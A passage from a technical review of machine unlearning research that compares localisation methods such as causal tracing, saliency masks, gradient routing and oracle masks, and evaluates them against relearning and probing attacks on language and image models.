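Their explanation is that an edit can override a fact without changing the place that stores it. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the network, so a large enough change in one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. This may be good enough for correcting an answer, but it is a problem for unlearning because the original fact may still be in the weights, as the birthdays were in Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen layers. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also found that ROME edits carried over poorly to reversed statements and synonyms. Hase and colleagues measured whether the answer changed, so their results don't show whether localisation helps remove the knowledge behind it.

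### Editing where the model looks up the fact

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) divide recall into two stages. In fact lookup, feed-forward layers add information about a subject, such as the sport an athlete plays, to the network's internal state. In extraction, later components turn that information into an answer. The paper uses the term "output tracing" for methods that score components by their effect on the answer, such as causal tracing and attribution patching. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to favour extraction, so that unlearning would block one route to the answer but leave the information available to other routes.

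They used Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and two sets of facts. The first lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or (American) football, and the second contains CounterFact statements that the model already knew. The two sets needed different ways of finding the lookup layers:

- For athletes, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sport from the internal state after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 of the other models, so they chose the feed-forward layers in these ranges.
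- CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes. They first looked for components with a large direct effect on the final answer, which they took to be the extraction stage. Then they intervened on the paths into that stage and kept the feed-forward layers whose contribution exceeded a fixed threshold.

After locating the layers, Guo and colleagues train all the weights in the chosen components by gradient descent, on a loss that combines the edited or forgotten facts, retained facts and general text. Gradients therefore still determine how each selected weight changes. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections contain the same number of trainable weights.

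In one task, the model had to unlearn the sport of every basketball player. The unlearning loss was based on $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. The derivative of $-\log(1-p)$ with respect to the correct answer's raw score is $p$, so the gradient is strong on facts the model knows well and weak on facts it has forgotten. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten players with the training prompt and with multiple-choice questions, then on retained athletes and MMLU.

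| Weights trained | Training prompt | Multiple choice | Retained athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| All weights | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

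A model edited using attribution patching appeared to forget completely, but it still answered most questions correctly when the format changed. This is good evidence that choosing components by their effect on the output can be a mistake. The evidence that editing lookup layers is better than no localisation is weaker, because training all the weights also brought multiple-choice accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing, with MMLU accuracy 1.8 points lower.

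The lookup layers had a clearer advantage when Guo and colleagues replaced the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, models edited in these layers gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. When they reassigned all the players of one sport to golf, most localisations performed about equally. On CounterFact, editing the lookup layers did best on multiple-choice questions and changed fewer related facts by mistake.

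### Relearning and probing

For the relearning attack, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half, as Deeb and Roger had done. The attack recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information after edits based on causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

However, the full comparison in their appendix shows that training all weights, all feed-forward layers or random components was "competitive" with training the lookup layers. The 63% mostly shows how badly output tracing did. The 20% is also hard to interpret, because random guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time. A score below that may mean that the model still gives the wrong answers it learned during editing, which doesn't prove that it has lost the right ones.

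The retraining attack could separate the methods only when the edit covered individual athletes. When the edit covered a whole sport, retraining on half of its players taught the model the answer for the rest, and the knowledge returned fully for every method. On CounterFact, recovery was at most 7% for every method, so the attack was too weak to separate them.

Guo and colleagues also used probes to test whether the original sport was still readable inside the edited models. They trained the probes on retained athletes and applied them to the edited ones. After edits based on output tracing, the probes could still identify the original sport in early layers, in some cases almost perfectly. After lookup edits, the probes identified the original sport least often and the new sport at the earliest layer. But Guo and colleagues had chosen the lookup layers because probes could first read the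 sport there, so training those layers was likely to affect this test more than the others. In Gemma 2 9B, training all weights or random feed-forward layers again did about as well as lookup edits.

### Controlling for the size of the edit

Even with equal numbers of trainable weights, one method may change more of them than another. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment, training a mask that set some weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. They used a penalty to keep the mask small and compared localisations at the same number of deleted weights. In the basketball task, masks based on output tracing needed fewer deletions to stop the model from answering the training prompt, but only masks in the lookup layers also removed the answers to multiple-choice questions. On CounterFact, lookup masks preserved other facts better, but tests with paraphrased prompts and related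 facts showed no significant difference.

The masks also test the claim that output tracing targets extraction. With about 6 million weights deleted on CounterFact, the causal-tracing mask removed 0.15% of the feed-forward weights in the extraction stage, 0.13% of those in the lookup layers, and 0.11% of the attention weights in the extraction stage. For attribution patching, the figures were 0.14%, 0.12% and 0.60%, in the same order. Only the last figure clearly indicates a focus on extraction, so the claim is better supported for attribution patching than for causal tracing.

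The learning rate could also have affected the main comparisons. Guo and colleagues found that the best rate depended strongly on the localisation, but they tuned it only for lookup layers, causal tracing and training all weights. They reused settings from one of these for the other selections. This may be why training random components barely changed the model's answers about basketball players.

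Manual work is a more practical limit, since each type of fact needed its own analysis and some choices rested on judgement. For example, attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the models represented an athlete's sport, but Guo and colleagues left them out because earlier research had attributed fact lookup to feed-forward layers. It is unclear how to apply the procedure to hazardous biology, where much of the knowledge does not pair a subject with a single attribute. There is also little evidence beyond MMLU on how these edits affect broad capabilities.

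### Choosing attention heads automatically

Tian and Zhou (2026), in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, avoid the manual analysis by learning which attention heads to select. They freeze the model and multiply each head's output $z$ by $1+A$, where $A$ is a list of trainable numbers that start near zero. They train $A$ to lower the ordinary loss on the forget set, with a penalty that keeps most entries small, and select the heads whose entries grow most. When $A$ is near zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to $A$ is the head's output times the gradient with respect to that output. The selection therefore begins as gradient times activation, but further training can take it beyond this first-order estimate.

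The selected heads are not the weights that unlearning changes. Tian and Zhou unlearn with RMU and use the selection to decide where to add an adversarial perturbation, a vector $\delta$ that they add to a head's output. The training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the model's weights with the RMU loss.
2. Hold the weights fixed and train the perturbations to bring the model's predictions on forget text back to those of the original model.

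The idea resembles sharpness-aware unlearning, except that it perturbs activations instead of weights. But Tian and Zhou say the first step runs without the perturbations, so it's unclear how training would make the weights robust to them.

They tested the method on Zephyr 7B, which answered 64.6% of the WMDP biology questions correctly before unlearning. Fine-tuning on 10 forget examples raised accuracy from 29.9% to 33.3% with their method and from 29.1% to 48.4% with plain RMU. After 50 examples, accuracy reached 57.8% with their method and 63.9% with RMU, so the method mainly delayed relearning. It resisted fine-tuning on Wikipedia text no better than RMU did.

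To separate localisation from adversarial training, they also perturbed random heads and all heads in the layer that RMU uses:

| Heads perturbed | Accuracy before attack | After 25 examples | After 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 29.9% | 46.6% | 57.8% |
| Random quarter | 30.8% | 54.9% | 61.8% |
| Random half | 32.2% | 51.1% | 59.9% |
| Random three quarters | 35.7% | 47.8% | 59.7% |
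| All | 36.1% | 45.2% | 56.9% |

Perturbing every head gave slightly lower accuracy after the attack than perturbing only the selected ones, so most of the robustness seems to come from the adversarial training. Selecting heads had its clearest benefit before the attack, when accuracy was 6 points lower than with every head perturbed. After the attack, it also worked better than perturbing a random quarter of the heads, but Tian and Zhou don't give the number of selected heads in this comparison, so the two sets may differ in size. They also report no score for general abilities, so we can't tell whether any of these versions resisted relearning because it had damaged the model more.

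## Do selected weights work better than random ones?

A weight mask selects which weights can change and also limits how many. The limit alone can help, because a model with half its weights frozen usually keeps more of its original behaviour. Comparing a masked method with an unmasked one measures both effects together. To separate them, researchers need to compare the selected mask with a random one that leaves the same number of weights free. If unlearning works just as well with the random mask, the score used to rank the weights did not help.

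Comparing complete methods introduces even more confounding factors. SalUn, for example, differs from gradient ascent in its loss and training schedule as well as its mask. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can combine any way of selecting weights with any training algorithm, so they can test the two separately.

### What earlier comparisons left open

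For classifiers, Fan and colleagues compared SalUn's saliency mask only with no mask, and they searched different ranges of learning rates for the two versions. When the model had to forget half of the CIFAR-10 training images, the mask reduced the average gap to a retrained model from 6.65 to 2.65 points, but accuracy on the retain set fell from 99.6% to 94.3%. (The unmasked gap is 4.95 in a second table, apparently because that table repeats the accuracies from the 10% forget set.) When the model had to forget a whole class, it recognised 11% of that class's images without the mask and 0.1% with it. Fan and colleagues compared the mask with a random one only in sample pictures from an image generator, and they reported no quality scores for that comparison.

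*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) examines what remains inside a classifier after it forgets a class. In a classifier, a feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, and a final linear layer turns those numbers into a score for each class. A linear probe freezes the feature extractor and trains a new final layer on labelled images of every class, including the forgotten one. If the probe recognises the forgotten class, the features still separate it from the others.

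Random relabelling, the unlearning step that SalUn uses, lowered the models' own accuracy on the forgotten classes to below 4% with or without the saliency mask. The probe's accuracy on those classes was much higher:

| Classes forgotten | No mask | Saliency mask | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of CIFAR-10 | 92.5% | 92.6% | 77.4% |
| 3 of CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 89.6% | 67.3% |
| 1 of CIFAR-100 | 79.0% | 77.8% | 85.2% |
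| 10 of CIFAR-100 | 72.1% | 72.7% | 60.9% |
| 1 of TinyImageNet | 58.0% | 55.6% | 46.4% |
| 20 of TinyImageNet | 57.8% | 56.5% | 30.4% |

The mask never changed the result by more than 2.4 points. In five of the six settings, it kept accuracy on the retained classes up to 0.7 points higher. But Gao and colleagues did not test a random mask, so freezing any half of the weights might have done the same.

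The last column also shows why probe results should be compared with those of the retrained model. A model that has never seen a class can still have features that separate it, because features learned from other images are often good enough. A probe suggests that something remains from training on the forgotten class only if it scores higher on the unlearned model than on the retrained one, and for one class of CIFAR-100 it did not.

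### A comparison that changes only the mask

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues added the missing control in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with about 11 million weights, and made it forget one class at a time under four conditions:

- The saliency mask frees the half of the weights with the largest forget gradients, as in SalUn.
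- The random mask frees a random half.
- The Fisher mask frees the half with the highest Fisher information on the forget set.
- With no mask, every weight can change.

Every condition used the same starting model, loss, learning rate and ten passes of training. Habbati and colleagues took these settings from SalUn's published code, so any bias in them should favour the saliency mask. They tested all ten classes of CIFAR-10 and ten of the hundred in CIFAR-100, with three random seeds for each class.

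In addition to a linear probe, they used prototype recovery, a test based on an attack by Ha, Park and Yoon (2025), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*. The attacker averages the features of a few forgotten images, here five, to get a prototype $p$ for the class. An image with features $\phi$ then counts as recovered if $p$ is closer to it than the prototype of any other class. The attacker can build this rule into the model without any training, because

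$$-\lVert\phi-p\rVert^2 = 2p\cdot\phi-\lVert p\rVert^2-\lVert\phi\rVert^2,$$

and the last term is the same for every class. Setting the final layer's weights for each class to $2p$ and its constant to $-\lVert p\rVert^2$ therefore gives the nearest prototype the highest score.

If an ordinary significance test finds no difference between two masks, that doesn't show they work equally well, because the data may simply be too noisy. Habbati and colleagues instead used an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points, about the size of the variation between seeds. Two masks count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between -5 and +5 points, which rules out a larger true difference in either direction.

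### The masks made no measurable difference

All four conditions reduced the model's own accuracy on the forgotten class to about zero. Prototype recovery gave these averages:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| Saliency mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| Fisher mask | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
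| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class was almost as easy to recover as before unlearning, whichever weights were allowed to change. Based on the results for each class, the difference in recovery between the saliency and random masks had a 90% interval of -1.7 to 0.5 points, well within the margin. Recovery was about 50 points above the retrained model's level, so the test had plenty of room to detect a benefit.

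Masks that freed 10%, 30% or 70% of the weights gave similar results on three classes. The forgotten images also stayed in a tight cluster after unlearning. Their silhouette score, which is 1 for a compact, well-separated group and around 0 for one that overlaps its neighbours, was 0.66 in the original model, between 0.61 and 0.68 after unlearning, and -0.09 in the retrained model.

Prototype recovery on CIFAR-100 can't show whether selected weights work better than random ones. All four conditions scored about the same as the retrained model, and an untrained network scored only three points lower, so the measure had almost no room to show further forgetting. The results were also very noisy. Without a mask, recovery of the maple tree class ranged from 13% to 57% across seeds. The interval for saliency against random masks runs from -5.8 to 3.5 points, which narrowly fails to meet the margin.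 Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would need about 40 classes to settle the comparison.

The linear probe was less noisy, and its results for the four conditions differed by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. These differences passed the equivalence test, but the margin was too wide. The probe recognised 98.0% of forgotten CIFAR-10 images after unlearning with the saliency mask and 91.8% after retraining. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 92.5% and 87.4%. With only five or six points between unlearning and retraining, a mask could remove most of that gap and still count as equivalent. The small measured differences are better evidence of equivalence than the test result.

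### Does gradient concentration explain the tie?

Habbati and colleagues attribute the tie to where the gradient is largest. ResNet-18 has four groups of layers followed by the final classifier. Before they applied any mask, the last two groups and the classifier accounted for about 92% of the forget gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries) on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. For the retain gradient, the figures were 95% and 79%. On this account, the masks all end up changing the same part of the network because the update they act on already falls mostly in the late layers. Comparisons with the original model partly support this, since the features changed little until the last group of layers, where they changed by similar amounts in the masked and unmasked versions.

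However, the late layers also contain most of the weights. The paper's breakdown of the saliency mask implies that these layers hold about 94% of the weights, so 92% of the energy is roughly what an even spread would give. The saliency mask freed a larger share of the early weights than of the late ones, 67% in the first group and 48% in the last on CIFAR-10. A random mask also frees mostly late-layer weights, because most weights are there. The gradient of the relabelling loss, which determines the updates, was more concentrated in the late layers than the forget gradient was, at 99% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. Only the CIFAR-10 figure is above the late layers' share of the weights.

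The second part of their explanation is that saliency masks are not specific to the class. They measured the overlap of two masks with the Jaccard index $J$, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Two random masks that each free half the weights have an expected $J$ of about 1/3, since a quarter of all weights are in both and three quarters are in at least one. On CIFAR-10, masks for different classes had an average $J$ of 0.397, and a class's mask overlapped with one computed from retained data by almost the same amount, 0.395. Habbati and colleagues convert the first figure into a specificity index,

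$$\frac{J-\tfrac13}{1-\tfrac13}=\frac{0.397-0.333}{0.667}\approx0.10,$$

and describe the low value as weak specificity. The value for CIFAR-100 was 0.11.

But the index is 0 when masks overlap only by chance and 1 when every class has the same mask, so a low value means that masks for different classes overlap only slightly more than random ones. An overlap of 0.397 means that two classes' masks share 57% of their weights, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The similar overlap with retained data is also expected, because the retained data consist of the other classes.

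Other comparisons suggest that the masks depend on the images. Masks computed from the same images with scrambled labels overlapped by 0.67, and the saliency and Fisher masks for the same class overlapped by 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. Computing masks from two separate samples of the same class could show whether the masks reflect the class or only the particular images. Either way, the saliency mask selected partly different weights for different classes, and this selection did not affect how much remained recoverable.

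### Forcing the change into early layers

In the most informative test of the explanation that unlearning depends on the late layers, Habbati and colleagues froze the last group of layers and the classifier, leaving only the earlier 25% of the weights free to change. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs, though training on CIFAR-100 usually took two or three passes instead of one. They conclude that the model can stop predicting a class without any change to its late weights. Gao and colleagues found that training only the final layer produced similar forgetting in the model's answers.

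A simpler explanation for the tie is that the loss depends only on the model's answers, which can change in many ways while the network's features stay separable. Updating a random half of the weights is more than enough to produce one of these changes.

The intervention also showed that the location of the change can matter. On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery was 59.0% when only early layers could change and 25.5% with the saliency mask. The linear probe results were nearly the same, at 92.2% and 92.5%. Late updates had moved the forgotten images away from where a simple average could identify them, but a trained probe still could. In an audit based only on prototypes, the late updates would have appeared equal to retraining.

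This difference of more than 30 points limits what we can conclude from the random-mask result. A random mask frees about half of the weights in every layer, so it tests the choice of individual weights but provides little evidence about the choice of layers. The early mask also freed half as many weights as the others, so comparing it with the saliency mask doesn't completely isolate the effect of location.

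### How far the result reaches

Habbati and colleagues tested one architecture, mostly with masks of one size, and only on forgetting whole classes. SalUn's main results came from forgetting random images, where the aim is to hide which examples were in the training data, and a mask could still help with that. Habbati and colleagues also matched the amount of training across masks rather than the amount of disruption, and their tables do not give retained accuracy for each mask. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether saliency masks protect other knowledge better than random ones.

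There may also be a problem with the loss. The paper describes the new labels as random, but the errors follow a pattern. After unlearning on CIFAR-10, the model most often classified airplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, and so on down the dataset's alphabetical list of classes, with trucks classified as airplanes. On CIFAR-100, the unmasked model did the same for nine of the ten classes, classifying pears as pickup trucks and tanks as telephones. Habbati and colleagues attribute the errors to similarity between classes, but the code more likely gave every forgotten image the next label in the list. This doesn't bias the comparison between masks, because they all used the same loss. But moving a whole class to one new label doesn't push the network to break up the class's cluster, so this loss may leave features more intact than random labels would.

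Every condition left the class recoverable on CIFAR-10, so the tie is between masks that all failed. The choice of weights might matter more with a loss that did remove the class from the features. There is some evidence that this failure is common. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared features using a similarity score that is 1 when two models arrange the images in the same way. Selective synaptic dampening, the Fisher-based method, reduced accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class to zero, but its features scored only 0.60 against those of retrained models. The original model scored 0.58, while separately retrained models scored 0.80 with each other. A similar mismatch appeared in a larger ResNet and a small vision transformer, but Yong and colleagues did not compare masks.

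Recovering a class from frozen features also differs from relearning it. Ha and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few forgotten images mostly failed to restore a class, even though a prototype made from a few images succeeded. Two masks with equal prototype recovery could therefore still differ in how quickly fine-tuning undoes the forgetting. Habbati and colleagues ran one relearning test, but they retrained only the final layer and used no forgotten images, so the test could not reveal such a difference.

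### What this means for language models

The experiment is a good reason to distrust claims about selected weights that haven't been tested against random ones, including claims about language models. *ReLearn* (2025) describes SURE, a language-model method that computes the norm of the forget gradient for each module and trains only the highest-scoring modules. All else being equal, a module with more weights has a larger norm, so this score could favour the same large modules for any forget set. Comparing SURE with training random modules that have the same total number of weights would show whether the ranking helps.

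But the tie may not carry over to language models. In most of them, the repeated layers all have the same number of weights, so a late block would not hold most of the weights the way it does in ResNet-18. Language models also store facts that can't be inferred from general knowledge, such as a random person's birthday, whereas general visual features can separate a class the model never saw. If a probe finds that birthday after unlearning, the model must have kept it. A well-chosen mask for such facts would therefore have more to remove, and tests could measure its success more clearly.

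The comparisons with random masks in the language-model studies of WAGLE and the gradient ratio do not establish whether selected weights work better than random ones. Neither study ran a relearning attack after the comparison, and neither could check whether the selected weights were the ones that stored the knowledge, because that requires a model in which the experimenter knows where the knowledge is.

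## Does unlearning work better when the true location is known?

Researchers can test whether knowing the true location helps by teaching a model new facts while training only a chosen set of weights. An oracle mask marks these weights, and so records where the facts went. Researchers can then restrict unlearning to the oracle mask and compare the result with unlearning in randomly chosen weights. If the true location gives no advantage, a better way of finding it would not help either.

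### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

To store a few facts in chosen weights, it is enough to freeze all the others. A model that learns from many kinds of text at once needs a different mask for each kind. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, provide this by replacing a layer's activations $a$ during training with

$$a' = m\odot a+(1-m)\odot \text{sg}(a).$$

The mask $m$ depends on the example. The stop-gradient operator $\text{sg}$ passes a value forward but blocks its gradient during backpropagation. Since $a'=a$, the model's prediction doesn't change. But backpropagation multiplies the gradient by $m$, so where a unit's mask is 0, the example doesn't update the weights that feed that unit.

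The unit's outgoing weights can still change, because their gradient is the unit's activation times the gradient at the next layer's output, and the mask affects neither. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) therefore compute the gradient of every weight as usual and then set the gradients of protected weights to zero.

Both groups use routing to make knowledge removable. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but also by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After they briefly repaired the model on web text and retrained it on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text. In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, the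 method resisted relearning about as well as RMU once they had corrected for general damage, and less well than training without the forget set.

Shilov and colleagues got clearer results with a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved weights so the rest of the network learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

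They then retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text. The model needed 350 steps to reach the biology loss of a model trained on everything, the same number as a model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50. The method slightly raised the model's loss on general text, as if the model had received about 5% less training.

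Removal can therefore last if the knowledge is in known weights and the rest of the network does not depend on them. But this method has to shape the model from the start of training, so it doesn't show whether knowing the location would help an ordinary unlearning method applied to a finished model.

### Can localisation methods find planted knowledge?

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted knowledge in known weights. They took 156 sentences defining things that had become well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the model's value vectors (each the outgoing weights of one feed-forward neuron) and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. They then tested whether five localisation methods could find those neurons.

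The two best methods train a mask. They freeze the model, multiply each neuron's activation by a number between 0 and 1, and train these numbers to reproduce the sentence with as few active neurons as possible. In the version called Hard Concrete, each number is random during training:

$$\hat m_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}+\log m_i\right)\right).$$

Here $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $m_i$ is the value to train, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A small $\beta$ pushes the mask value $\hat m_i$ close to 0 or 1. The neuron's score is $\sigma(\log m_i)=m_i/(1+m_i)$, which equals the probability that $\hat m_i$ is above one half. A neuron with $m_i=9$ has a score of 0.9.

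When the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and Hard Concrete was allowed to select 0.5%, it found over 80% of the right ones in three of the four models. Random selection would find 0.5% of them. The other methods also did far better than chance, and ranking neurons by their activations was the weakest. Chang and colleagues think trained masks do best because training evaluates many neurons together. A mask may still miss duplicates. Training looks for a small set of neurons that is enough to produce the text, so if two neurons each hold a copy, it can keep one and drop the other. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) later used Hard Concrete and integrated gradients as baselines for locating memorised text after training.

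Chang and colleagues also tried the methods on text that models memorised during their original training. Nobody knows the true location of such text, so they switched off the neurons each method selected and measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia 6.9B, an open language model.

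| Method | Target text | Other memorised texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming (the other trained mask) | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Integrated gradients seem to do the least damage to other texts, but they also remove less of the target. With only 0.1% of the neurons switched off, Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 points on other texts, so it was about as selective as integrated gradients at similar levels of forgetting.

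No method found neurons specific to one text. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons for one postal address often damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods may have been imprecise, or the model may store related texts in the same neurons.

### Random weights worked as well as the true location

In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) first tested whether existing localisation methods help unlearning on TOFU, making Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B forget a tenth of the fictitious authors. They scored every value vector by its activations, by MemFlex or by WAGLE, then compared running NPO on the top-scoring 10% with running it on a random 10%.

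They measured the whole trade-off between forgetting and retention, since one method may simply unlearn more strongly than another. They mixed the original and unlearned weights in different proportions to get a series of models, from no forgetting to nearly complete forgetting. For each model, they plotted 1 minus the extraction strength on the forget set against the extraction strength on the retain set. The area under this curve is high if the model can forget a lot without losing much else.

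Their second measure is TOFU's forget quality at the point where general utility has dropped to 95% of its original value. Forget quality is the logarithm of the p-value from a test that compares the model with one trained without the forget set. It is near 0 if the test detects no difference between them, and it was about -20 before unlearning.

| Value vectors trained | Llama: area | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: area | OLMo: forget quality |
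|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | -14.87 | 0.582 | -14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | -16.84 | 0.542 | -14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | -15.97 | 0.508 | -16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | -16.61 | 0.517 | -15.17 |

Random selection scored best in every column, though its lead over WAGLE in area on Llama is no larger than the variation between random masks. WAGLE normally scores single weights, so Lee and colleagues also ran it that way, training 80% of the weights, and random selection again did better on both measures. With a smaller share of the vectors, or with RMU in place of NPO, WAGLE had a slightly larger area but worse forget quality than random selection. Lee and colleagues tested MemFlex only on value vectors, although it was designed to select whole modules, and they did not test trained masks, the best localisation method in Chang and colleagues' comparison.

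The learning rates suggest why selection failed. Lee and colleagues adjusted the rate for each method until the model had forgotten almost all of the forget set, and the random vectors needed a rate six times as high as those chosen by activations or WAGLE. The chosen vectors therefore probably had a stronger effect on the forget set, but they seem to have had a stronger effect on the retain set too, so the trade-off was no better.

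These methods could also have failed because they selected the wrong vectors. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge:

1. They trained all the weights on the retain set only, which gave them an exact model of what unlearning should achieve.
2. They chose a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only these to learn the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set in the same vectors (the oracle condition) or in a different random 10% that had played no part in learning it.

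They repeated this with five random choices of vectors, both models and four unlearning losses: NPO, RMU, a weighted form of gradient ascent, and a loss that trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know". Across 16 comparisons between the oracle and random conditions, the oracle had the better average in nine and the random vectors in seven, and no p-value was below 0.3. On LUME, the benchmark with synthetic personal details, the areas were 0.482 for the oracle and 0.473 for random vectors, with a p-value of 0.44.

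Lee and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but on TOFU the average areas differed by at most 0.007. MemFlex trailed random selection by 0.04 and 0.07 in the first experiment, and this experiment would probably have detected an effect of that size.

Unlearning did not work well in either condition. The best average forget quality, -8.56 for NPO with the oracle on Llama, corresponds to a p-value below 0.001, so the model was easy to distinguish from one never trained on the forgotten authors. Even when the location is known, these losses damage general utility long before they reach the target.

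### How other weights can cancel a fact

The losses in these experiments depend on the model's answers or, with RMU, on its activations at one layer, so they don't give each layer a target. Lee and colleagues wondered whether this had kept the oracle's information from helping, so they tried a loss that trains the feed-forward layers directly. It minimises the squared distance between each layer's output and that of the same layer in the model trained only on the retain set. Llama again did about as well with random vectors as with the oracle.

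This is possible because a feed-forward layer adds up its neurons' value vectors, each multiplied by the neuron's activation. Suppose that planting a fact raised one entry of neuron 1's value vector by 0.5, and that the question activates neurons 1 and 2 at strengths of 2 and 1. The planted change raises the layer's output by $2\times0.5=1$. Lowering the same entry for neuron 2 by 1 cancels it:

$$2\times0.5-1\times1=0.$$

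The layer now gives the output it would give if the model had never learned the fact, although neuron 1 still stores it. If a differently worded question activates the neurons at 2 and 0.4, the output rises by 0.6, which recovers most of the fact. Fine-tuning could also restore the fact by undoing the change to neuron 2. Reversing the change to neuron 1 instead removes the fact for any combination of activations.

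Unlearning in random vectors may therefore match the oracle until someone tries to bring the knowledge back. Lee and colleagues did not run a relearning attack, so their experiments can't show whether this happens.

### LACUNA tests precision and relearning

LACUNA, a testbed that Boglioni and colleagues released in 2026, combines planted knowledge with such an attack. They divided 1,200 synthetic people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into six groups and gave each group a mask covering a random 5% of the weights. The masks do not overlap. They then continued the original training of two open models, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 3 7B, on a mixture of personal details and general text. Text about a person could update only the weights in their group's mask, while general text could update all the weights.

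The forget set comes from three groups and the retain set from three others, so the facts to forget and the facts to keep are in different weights. The masks could not be much smaller, because neither model memorised enough of the details when each group had 1% or 2% of the weights.

To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues score each weight by how unlearning changed it, for instance by the size of the change or how far it reversed the change made by planting. They calculate the AUC, which is the probability that a random weight inside the forget mask scores higher than a random weight outside it. The AUC is 0.5 for a method that changes weights indiscriminately and 1 for a perfectly precise one. For each method, they report the highest AUC that any of the scoring rules gives.

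They tested SimNPO, MemFlex and AlphaEdit, along with an oracle method that runs gradient difference only on the weights in the forget mask. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | Forget tokens still correct | Retain tokens correct | Change in MMLU (points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | -1.5 | 0.500 |
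| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | -1.8 | 0.515 |
| Oracle | 1.6% | 100% | -1.2 | 0.915 |

The oracle can't change any weight outside the mask, so its AUC is high by construction. An AUC of 0.915 is what we would expect if it had changed about 83% of the weights inside the mask.

The experiment's design also partly explains the low values for the other methods. The masks cover single weights scattered across the model, so about the same share of every large matrix is masked, roughly 15% for the whole forget set. MemFlex selects whole modules and AlphaEdit edits particular matrices, so neither could separate masked from unmasked weights, whichever modules or matrices it chose. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the edited components and found no improvement.

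Plain gradients have a similar problem. Many masked and unmasked weights share the same inputs and outputs, so their gradients are little help in identifying which of them stored the fact. LACUNA therefore shows that these methods cannot find scattered single weights, but they might still find a layer or group of neurons that stores something.

### The oracle leaked least, but not on every field

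For the relearning attack, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model to answer questions about other people whose details it had memorised. They then questioned it about 100 people from the forget set and counted how many had their details revealed at least once in 200 attempts. Many email addresses came back after unlearning with MemFlex and AlphaEdit, fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with the oracle.

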